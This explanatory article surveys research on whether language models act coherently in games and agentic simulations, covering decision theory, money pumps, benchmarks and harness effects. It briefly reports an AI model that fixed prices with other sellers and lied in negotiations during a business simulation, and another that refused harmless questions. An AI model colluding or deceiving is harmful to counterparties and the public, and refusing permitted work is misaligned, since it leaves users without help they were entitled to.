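# Whether frontier language models act coherently in strategic and agentic simulations

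## What coherent action means and how it is tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies and researchers now assign such models a part, such as a negotiator, a head of state in a crisis, the manager of a shop or a respondent in a survey, and have them make one decision after another. Some of these exercises are games with a handful of moves. Others are simulations, which are constructed settings where the model's actions have consequences only inside the setting, and these sometimes run for thousands of steps. Social scientists hope to learn about people from these exercises, and AI developers want to know how a model would handle money or authority before anyone gives it real control of them.

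Both uses depend on coherence, meaning that a model's choices, beliefs and statements fit together, whether or not they are correct or good. If a simulated minister prefers a truce to a war in one answer and a war to a truce in the next, though nothing has changed, neither answer helps predict a third. The concept comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Most of the tests come from there or from game theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers in this field use words like "belief" and "preference" as shorthand for patterns in what a model writes and does, and whether anything more lies behind those patterns is a separate dispute.

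### From language model to agent

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the numbers inside a neural network until it predicts well how text continues, across a huge body of human writing. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token given all the earlier ones, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants, so to predict it well the network needs some working model of both characters as well as of grammar.

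In post-training, developers reinforce the replies they like in conversations between a user and an assistant. Marks and colleagues argue that this mostly selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", from the many the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Reasoning models also learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer puts it in a loop in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. In a simulated shop, for example, the programmer writes an opening text that describes the role of manager, the starting balance and the available commands. The model writes a command, such as an order for forty cans of lemonade. An ordinary program carries out the order, subtracts the cost, and adds the new balance and the day's sales to the text.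 The model then continues the longer text with its next command. On day 90, the agent can use information from day 1 only if it is in that text or in notes that the program lets it keep.

The opening text assigns the model a role but does not settle every detail of it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a person picks an object at the start and sticks to it, whereas a model gives answers consistent with its earlier ones and only at the end names an object that fits them all. If that last reply is regenerated, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easily fixed by having the model write the object down in a hidden monologue at the start. Similarly, an agent that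 has not written down its plan or goal may not have one yet. Their analysis concerned models that had only been pretrained, and they left open how much post-training changes this behavior.

### Why one prompt yields different answers

At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it to the text and repeats. If a model puts 70% on "accept" and 30% on "reject", about three runs in ten will end in a rejection even though the prompt is the same. The effect compounds for an agent, because each sampled action becomes part of the text that the next action continues.

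Users can turn the randomness down, but answers often vary even at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process requests in larger batches when they are busy, and batch size affects the order of additions, so other people's traffic can alter an answer. Reasoning models are affected most. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how tiny rounding differences in the early tokens grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

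This has a plain consequence for testing. Suppose a tester asks a model once each to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A. A model that tosses a coin every time will produce one of eight patterns of answers, and two of the eight are circular, so it will look circular a quarter of the time. A model with a perfectly good ranking that picks its favourite in 90% of draws will still look circular in 9% of such trials. One transcript is therefore weak evidence of anything, and careful testers put the same question many times. (The share of a model's total error that comes from variation between attempts has its own name, error-incoherence, and is a different measurement from the ones that follow.)

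### Five kinds of coherence

Researchers use the word for several properties, which a model can have separately.

| Kind | What the tester compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Among choices | Choices between different pairs of outcomes | A negotiator takes cash over shares, shares over land, and land over cash |
| Across descriptions | One choice told in different words or as a different story, with the same options and payoffs | A player shares when the game is about a pasture and grabs when it is about oil |
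| Between belief and action | A forecast and the move that follows it | A general expects an attack with 90% probability, wants to prevent it, and leaves the border empty |
| Between role and conduct | The traits or opinions of a character and its behaviour | A respondent who reports firm opposition to a tax endorses it two replies later |
| Over time | The goal at the start and the actions much later | A shop manager told to maximise profit spends its last months on a dispute with a supplier |

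*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper on how to test models against the axioms of decision theory, points out that a model's stated probabilities could be consistent with one another, and so could its choices, even if the model doesn't use those probabilities to choose.

Andrews also offers two practical rules. The tester should fix one role for each batch of questions, because a weather forecaster and an anxious farmer can reasonably give different probabilities. The tester should also count it as a violation if rewording alone changes the answer. Both rules are sensible, but they don't settle cases where a new wording may also suggest a new role. A story about friends and a story about business rivals may have the same payoffs but suggest different roles. If the model answers them differently, the tester has to decide whether it was inconsistent or was responding to the change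 in role.

### Competence, human-likeness and good goals

Coherence is easily confused with competence, which is how well a model does at a task. A shop manager that sells everything at half of cost every day follows a consistent rule but goes bankrupt. A negotiator may close good deals on average even though its lowest acceptable price changes with the phrasing of the offer. Beliefs can also be coherent but inaccurate. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of none every morning is coherent but nearly always wrong.

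Acting like a human is also different from acting coherently. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed agents built on small open models about their opinions and then had them talk in pairs. Agreement fell as opinions diverged, much as it does among people. But pairs that shared a strong dislike agreed far less than pairs that shared a strong liking, although the survey answers matched equally well in both cases. The conversations looked human but did not follow from the agents' own profiles. However, the researchers based their expectations on theories of human behaviour, so some of these failures could come from agents consistently following a rule that people don't.

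A third question is whether the model's goals are good. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, ran a business under instructions to maximise profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. This conduct fits the goal fairly well, which shows that a model can act coherently and still behave badly.

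### The money pump

The classic argument against incoherent choice is the money pump. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units.

| Swap | Holds afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 10 |
| Pays 1 to trade A for C | C | 9 |
| Pays 1 to trade C for B | B | 8 |
| Pays 1 to trade B for A | A | 7 |

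The chooser preferred what it received in every swap, yet it ends up where it began with three units fewer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. The chooser violates transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Its preferences also can't be described by a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the chooser always prefers the outcome with the higher number, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

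An obvious objection is that a chooser with any foresight would see the money pump coming. Gustafsson (2022) grants this in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical study of these cases. The chooser can reason backwards from the last swap. If it held B, it would pay to get A back, so accepting the second swap would leave it with A and 7 units. Refusing would leave it with C and 9 units, and it prefers C to A. It therefore stops after one trade and avoids the pump.

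A rearranged version of the trades avoids this reply. The trader first offers to let the chooser keep A, with no further offers, for a fee of one unit. If the chooser refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The chooser again reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the middle offer it is therefore choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the opening offer it is therefore choosing between A less one unit and B, and it pays because it prefers A to B by more than the fee. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Foresight did not prevent this loss, because the loss results from the chooser's circular preferences.

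A chooser accused of irrationality could reply that getting A after refusing everything is a different outcome from simply getting A. Gustafsson answers that if choosers could divide outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices would ever be irrational. He proposes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Testers face the same question when they reword a choice for a language model and must decide whether it is still the same choice.

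A Dutch book is the equivalent of a money pump for stated beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. A bettor sells it two tickets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. The model spends $1.20 and collects $1, whatever the weather. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities avoids all such certain losses if and only if it obeys the rules of probability. Andrews bases one of the tests on this theorem. A tester can check whether the model's answers obey those rules without knowing whether it rains.

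### What coherence arguments establish

Some writers on AI have concluded from examples like these that any sufficiently advanced system will act as if it maximised expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The idea draws on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which a chooser's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that the chooser can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. Independence means that if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Continuity means that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

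The theorem contains nothing about exploitation. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues this at length: the link between violating an axiom and losing things one values comes from money-pump arguments, which need assumptions that may be false. The argument is weakest for completeness. Consider someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar comes with the egg. Their preferences are incomplete rather than tied, since a dollar would break a tie. A trader might lead them to pass up the egg for a chance at the album, and then to take the egg minus a dollar over the album. Neither step goes against a preference, but the person ends up a dollar short.

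But a simple policy prevents the loss: never accept something worse than an option already turned down. A person who has passed up the egg therefore takes the album. Thornley argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can always follow this policy without acting against any of those preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. The policy conflicts with Gustafsson's arguments, which assume that only the options still ahead should matter to a rational chooser. That assumption has some plausibility as a claim about ideal rationality, but it is much less secure as a prediction about machines, because a language-model agent can take an earlier refusal into account as long as it is still in its context.

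AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, perhaps too weak to matter in many cases. A system will correct an inconsistency on its own only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces losses large enough to matter, treats those losses as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. With today's models, developers mostly make these changes. They might remove an inconsistency because it costs them money, or only because they want the model to follow their own preferences, in which case coherence is a by-product.

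Coherence does not imply goals either. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises an objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. For example, a robot that twitches on the floor maximises the function that assigns the highest value to that exact sequence of twitches. Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. As AI Impacts presents the reply, real systems already have rough preferences before they become more consistent. A system that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve if it becomes more consistent, and is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of trades.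 It will waste less and so pursue what it already favoured more strongly. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about how systems change, and no theorem supports it.

Shah's point implies that a tester needs to specify the outcomes first, for example as amounts of money or bundles of goods at stated prices. If outcomes can be anything, every model passes. Once they are specified, a finite set of choices may or may not fit one ranking of them, and measuring how well it fits is a research programme in itself.

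### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

When other players are involved, the tester needs a little game theory. Suppose two states have signed an arms agreement, and each must decide whether to keep or break it without seeing the other's decision. A payoff matrix lists the points for each combination of decisions, with State 1's points first in each cell and State 2's second.

| | State 2 keeps | State 2 breaks |
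|---|---|---|
| **State 1 keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the other player will do. If State 1 thinks the other will keep the agreement with probability p, it gets 3p points on average by keeping it and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, by breaking it. Breaking is always the best response because 1 + 4p is larger than 3p for any p. The same holds for State 2, so both break the agreement and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If one state kept the agreement while the other still broke it, the state that kept it would get 0 points instead of 1.

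A single round of this game is a poor test of whether a model acts on its beliefs, because the best move is the same whatever the model believes. When the game is repeated, the best play depends on what kind of opponent State 1 expects. If State 2 keeps the agreement in the first of ten rounds and then copies State 1's previous move, State 1 earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points by breaking the agreement every time, 30 by keeping it every time, and 32 by keeping it for nine rounds and then breaking it. If State 2 breaks the agreement in every round, State 1 earns nothing by always keeping it and 10 points by always breaking it. A tester can therefore ask the model what kind of opponent it expects and compare the answer with how it plays.

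Keeping the agreement in a single round doesn't show that a model is incoherent either, because the model may value the other side's points. If it counts them equally with its own, keeping is worth 6 or 5 to it, depending on the other's move, and breaking is worth 5 or 2, so keeping is the best response to either move. The tester can call the choice a mistake only after telling the model to maximise its own points or measuring beforehand what it values. A player can also respond perfectly to a wrong forecast of the other's move. Equilibrium is a stricter standard because it requires the players' expectations about each other to be right.

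### Three readings of an inconsistent act

Suppose a model playing a head of state in a crisis simulation announces a withdrawal, then orders an attack on the next turn. The model may have failed by losing track of its own announcement. It may instead have faithfully portrayed an erratic leader, if the role or earlier events suggested one. Or it may have planned the attack all along and announced the withdrawal as a bluff, in which case only its public statement was inconsistent with its plan.

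Marks and colleagues separate the first two readings with an analogy from fiction. When a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have made the character wrong on purpose or may not have known the right temperature. In a real example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out in its reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. People rarely do this, and it makes little sense as a portrayal of anyone. Marks and colleagues guess that the model failed to combine two ideas about its character, that it tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions on arithmetic and that it knows arithmetic well.

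Shanahan and colleagues propose ways to test why a model says something false without examining its internals. The tester first regenerates the answer several times. If the model is making things up, the answers will vary widely, but if it is playing an honest character with wrong information, they will stay much the same. A deceptive character's answers may also stay the same, so the tester must also change the audience. In their example, a model plays a dishonest car dealer with two buyers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. The dealer has to lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, and a tester who plays both buyers will catch it.

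The same checks apply to the head of state. If the attack occurs in only two of twenty runs, failure or chance is the more likely explanation. If it disappears when the tester replaces the erratic leader with a steady one, the role was causing it. If the announcement is a bluff, it should change when the rival cannot hear it or already knows where the troops are. These checks may support more than one explanation, since a model can also play a bluffing leader badly. Scoring matters as much as diagnosis, because a tester who compares public statements with actions will count every successful bluff as incoherence, while one who compares the model's private plan with its actions will find nothing wrong.

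## How scale and broad training change consistency across tasks

A model in a simulation has to do many kinds of work. One playing a head of state may have to read a report, add up troop numbers, guess what a rival wants and word a threat, and a mistake in any of these can make its conduct look incoherent. Larger and more broadly trained models make fewer such mistakes, and the best of them repeat their successes more dependably. Their training mostly rewarded good predictions and correct answers, so consistency improved unevenly, as a side effect. Coherence here means only that a model that can do something does it again when a tester repeats the question or changes its details.

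### What scale and training each contribute

Scale means the size of a model, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), and the amount of data and computation that went into training it. During pretraining, developers track the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a power law as models grow, provided that data and computation don't run short:

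L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^α

N is the number of parameters, N꜀ is a constant fitted to the measurements, and α was about 0.076. Increasing the parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. A loss of 2 would fall to 1.68, and the typical probability of the correct token would rise from e⁻² = 13.5% to about 18.6%. The next tenfold increase brings the same proportional reduction but requires adding ten times as many parameters as the last one did. Later versions of the law include a minimum loss, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next.

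Some of this improvement is in consistency. If a document bans submarines on page 1, it probably won't permit them on page 9, so a model that keeps track of the ban predicts page 9 better. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall without any change in performance on a particular task. Many people in human writing also contradict themselves or change their minds when someone rewords the question, and a perfect predictor would reproduce these inconsistencies. Its output would also vary from run to run wherever people in the same situation choose differently.

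The next stage is instruction training, in which developers collect many tasks, such as translation, summarising and arithmetic, write them as instructions in varied wordings, and train the model on good replies. This could directly improve coherence across descriptions, because the training examples pair different wordings with the same answer. It also helps with tasks outside the training set. However, the examples are mostly separate. A model may learn from one set of examples to estimate the value of a used car and from another to haggle over one, and nothing in the procedure checks that its offers match its estimates. Developers usually also reward the replies that people prefer, and people may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance.

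In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes many chains of thought for a problem with a checkable answer, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful chains more probable. If training raises the model's success rate on a problem from six attempts in ten to nine, its answers agree with one another more often. The model can also use its written reasoning to record a plan and check it. But a program can check a sum or a piece of code more easily than whether a minister should prefer a truce, and rewarding each correct answer does not require the answers to be consistent with one another.

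### A benchmark of rationality

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tested 20 models in six domains: psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and collective behaviour. The models dated from 2022 to 2024 and ranged from one with 6 billion parameters to GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion. They answered questionnaires written for people, solved puzzles and played games against copies of themselves. One puzzle describes a study whose participants include 995 nurses and 5 doctors. John, one of the participants, lives in a fancy neighbourhood and invests a lot of time in his career. The scoring counts "nurse" as the rational guess at his job. The researchers converted the results to scores, mostly between 0 and 1, and compared them with human results from earlier research.

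Larger models generally scored higher, while the amount of training data showed no strong relationship with the scores. In game theory the smallest model, ChatGLM2, scored 0.36 and people scored 0.72. Google's text-bison reached 0.78 and was the only model to beat the human average, ahead of GPT-4. Three models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama, Meta's open model, did better than a Llama model of the same size. Scores in most domains also rose together, so a model that did well on one kind of test usually did well on others. That is some evidence for a shared ability that improves with scale. (Larger models' choices also fit a single ranking of outcomes better, which is a separate measurement.)

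The stronger models were still uneven across tasks. GPT-4o got every question right on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, while people scored 0.21. It also solved a card puzzle about enforcing a drinking age, but scored only 0.33 on abstract versions of the same kind of puzzle. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved both versions. But o1 scored 0 on a test for the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events, while GPT-4o scored 0.5 and Qwen-32B, a much smaller model, scored 1. Some of these tests have only a few questions, so a single answer can change a score a lot.

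Reasoning training did not always help. Across the cognitive science tests, o1 averaged 0.77 compared with GPT-4o's 0.68, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, averaged 0.75 compared with 0.79 for its ordinary model, V3. Zhou and colleagues suspected that reasoning models sometimes overthink.

The researchers also changed names and numbers in three well-known tests to check whether models were repeating answers from their training data. GPT-4o scored 0.882 before and after, while DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 0.647 to 0.588. All the published scores are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests that most of the changes reflect a difference of one question. Memorised answers probably don't explain the main result, but the check was small.

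The benchmark measures competence more than coherence. A few items test whether answers are consistent with each other, such as the one on the conjunction fallacy, in which someone rates two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone. Many others ask a model whether it agrees with descriptions of itself, such as "I frequently examine my feelings", and its agreement is weak evidence of how it makes decisions. In the games, a model can lose points for following one rule consistently. A model that always cooperates scores 0 in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the benchmark counts betrayals as rational, but does well in the version with no fixed end, where the benchmark rewards high payoffs. Game theory does treat the two versions differently, because a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in that round and, by backward reasoning, in every round before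 it.

### The 2024 warning about reliability

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024) reported a less encouraging result. Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and reworking information. They also asked people to judge how hard the questions were. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which reuses their data, there were 189 participants, all residents of the United States or Britain.

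Accuracy rose with size and instruction training, but the larger models still made mistakes on questions that people found easy, so users couldn't safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. Early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, whereas later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, and human checkers frequently missed the errors. Answers became more stable when questions were reworded, though some pockets of variation remained. "Less reliable" in the paper's title therefore means that people had more trouble telling when to trust a model, not that larger models contradicted themselves more.

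Researchers still disagree somewhat about how to summarize this literature. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) write that larger models are not necessarily more stable than smaller ones. They also write that small models are generally more susceptible to noise, and cite this as one reason for testing models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both statements can be true, since an average trend allows many exceptions. The models in the *Nature* study are several generations old, and newer tests measure repetition more directly.

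### One success and a dependable one

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on one attempt per question. Suppose a model succeeds 96% of the time, and a tester asks each question five times. If every attempt has an independent 4% chance of failure, all five succeed with probability 0.96⁵, or about 82%. But if the model always fails on the same 4% of questions and never on the rest, all five attempts succeed on 96% of questions. In a mixed case, where the model always fails on 2% of questions and its other failures are scattered evenly over the remaining 98%, all five attempts succeed on about 88% of questions.

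A tester can't tell from the single-try score which case applies, because it is 96% in both. A user can identify permanently failed questions beforehand and avoid them, whereas scattered failures can occur on any question. The difference also matters for coherence, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent. But if the five questions are different and drawn at random, the chance of five successes is about 82% in both cases. An agent's long task is more like this, except that an early error can also cause later ones.

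Testers use two measures to distinguish occasional success from consistent success. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k, so a developer who reports only pass@k can make an erratic model look excellent.

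### Easy questions, asked again and again

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied both measures to 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, in which the variants change names, layout or other details but keep the task. At least three of four people had to solve the original question in each family. The questions also had to be ones that at least one model on an earlier panel had answered incorrectly, so the results probably understate how well models handle everyday requests.

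Each of 18 models answered every question six times. A model that got a question right five times scored 83% on that question for a single try, but 33% for four successes in four tries, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs leave out the failure. The strictest measure required four successes in four tries on each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in all. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure.

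| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The middle columns show how much a model varies when the question stays the same. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model from Google, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is 31 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra it is less than half a point. If Astra's failures had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have managed four in a row about 91% of the time instead of 97.5%. So nearly all of its failures fell on the same questions. Averaged over the 18 models, about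 half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model failed all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. (Researchers measure a related split as error-incoherence, and its trend with scale depends on the task.)

The drop in the last column comes partly from variation between similar questions. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Some of these failures may reflect the difficulty of particular questions rather than incoherence across descriptions, because different models often failed the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question and did far better on the other three. That question was probably harder, even though the reviewers had judged the task to be the same.

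Stronger models were generally more dependable, with exceptions. Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%, compared with 80.5% for its flagship, Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused some harmless questions and refusals counted as failures. Kelly and colleagues also cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

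Part of the 2024 warning still holds. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than those that only three solved, and the categories people found easiest were often among the hardest for models. Choosing questions that models had failed may exaggerate this mismatch. The models also declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses.

These figures don't show that people are more consistent than models. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody asked them the same questions repeatedly or gave them the variants. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being correct, a person would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's errors may well cluster, so the true figure could be much higher.

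About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters little for a negotiation or crisis game played in text. On text-only question families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure. Explicit reasoning helped most with text-only questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its strict score on maths and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Gemini 4 Neon, however, did about as well at low effort as at its highest setting.

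### How the setup changes a score

Repeating a question measures how much a model's answers vary while the surrounding software stays fixed. For agents, changing that software can affect the result more than changing the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which an agent must explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it in November 2026. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the test's organisers, ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

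The two setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups, in which the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% and 99.9%. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to these two changes.

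An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the rules of a game from its notes, and it may reconstruct them differently. If this happened in a simulated shop, a tester could wrongly conclude that the agent had no stable plan for running it. The standard setup is still useful because it compares models from different companies under the same conditions and tests whether they can take good notes. The adapted setup is closer to how a customer would use the model. ARC Prize publishes both results, but comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score would confuse differences between the models with differences in their memory.

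More reasoning did not make up for the missing memory. On the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra had only its notes, it scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted setup, which kept its memory intact, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises that the weights were the same in both setups, and that the model did better with its memory and no reasoning than with only its notes and maximum reasoning.

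## Whether a model's choices fit one ranking of outcomes

A model's choices are coherent if a single ranking of outcomes reproduces what the model picks when shown two outcomes at a time. A tester can usually mark a reply to a benchmark question on its own, but a choice between two outcomes, such as a kayak and a horse, often has no right answer, so the tester checks whether it fits the model's other choices.

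### From forced choices to a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For each pair they tested, they labelled the outcomes Option A and Option B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked ten times in each order, then pooled the twenty replies into one percentage.

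Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The researchers queried about 9,000. They started with random pairs and then concentrated on outcomes that seemed close together in the ranking or that had rarely come up. To the results they fitted a random-utility model, which treats the value of an outcome as a quantity that wobbles from one reply to the next. The value of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

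P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, so Φ(0) is 50%. A computer adjusts each outcome's μ and σ until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones.

Suppose a model picks the kayak over the horse nine times out of ten when the kayak is Option A and seven times out of ten when it is Option B, or 80% of the time overall. If the fit gives the kayak μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.6, and the horse μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.8, the square root equals 1 and the formula predicts Φ(0.8), or about 79%. Some set of numbers will fit any single percentage, so the fit has to be tested on pairs that were not used to produce it. If comparisons with other outcomes have given a coffee mug μ = −0.3 and σ = 0.8, the formula predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the mug about 88% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues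 held back randomly chosen pairs and counted how often the model preferred the outcome that the fitted ranking placed higher. If a model's preferences were circular, such as kayak over horse, horse over mug and mug over kayak, many of these predictions would fail.

### The axioms as tests

A good fit suggests that a model roughly obeys the four axioms behind expected utility. Each rules out a different kind of behaviour.

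| Axiom | Behaviour it rules out |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A minister can't rank a trade deal against a border treaty, and still can't when the deal improves slightly |
| Transitivity | A minister prefers a truce to sanctions, sanctions to war, and war to a truce |
| Continuity | A general rejects every plan with any chance of defeat, however small the chance and however large the gain |
| Independence | A player prefers a kayak to a horse, but a 10% chance of the horse to a 10% chance of the kayak |

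Forced choices are a poor test of completeness, because a model that must reply "A" or "B" cannot report that the two are tied or that it cannot compare them. Mazeika and colleagues used the strength of a model's preferences as a proxy, reasoning that a model with fewer pairs it cannot compare will favour one option more strongly. But this measure counts indifference against a model, even though indifference satisfies completeness. A better test would add a dollar to one option and check whether that settles the choice, as it would if the model were indifferent.

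### Tidier rankings in stronger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, using scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as their measure of scale. The exam directly measures competence, which usually rises with scale. Models with higher scores gave more decisive answers, and a single ranking of outcomes fitted their choices better. The correlation between exam score and fit was 0.76.

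For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the fitted ranking predicted 92.0% of the held-back choices. The researchers ran the same procedure on a program that answered at random and got 50.3%, so the fitting does not produce a predictive ranking from random answers. GPT-4o also chose its favourite in each pair in 90.3% of replies on average. The random program averaged 58.7%, about the share expected for the more common side in twenty coin tosses.

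To look for preference cycles, the researchers drew three outcomes at random and calculated the probability that the model's choices among them would form a cycle. For the largest models, it was below 1%. (The paper gives GPT-4o's figure as a logarithm, −1.61, which would be about 2.5% in base 10.) This test is fairly easy to pass because the outcomes are so varied. Three random entries might be an asteroid impact, a 10% fall in global poverty and a gift of ten dollars, and almost any chooser with common sense would rank those consistently. Cycles are most likely among outcomes of similar value, and random draws seldom pick three of those.

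The expected-utility test is more demanding because it depends on the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose the fit gives $100 a utility of 0.4 and $0 a utility of −0.6. An even chance of either should then have a utility of −0.1. If the model's choices place the gamble at −0.3, the error is 0.2. Mazeika and colleagues found that these errors were smaller in models with higher exam scores, with a correlation of −0.87. The same trend held when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with an election result.

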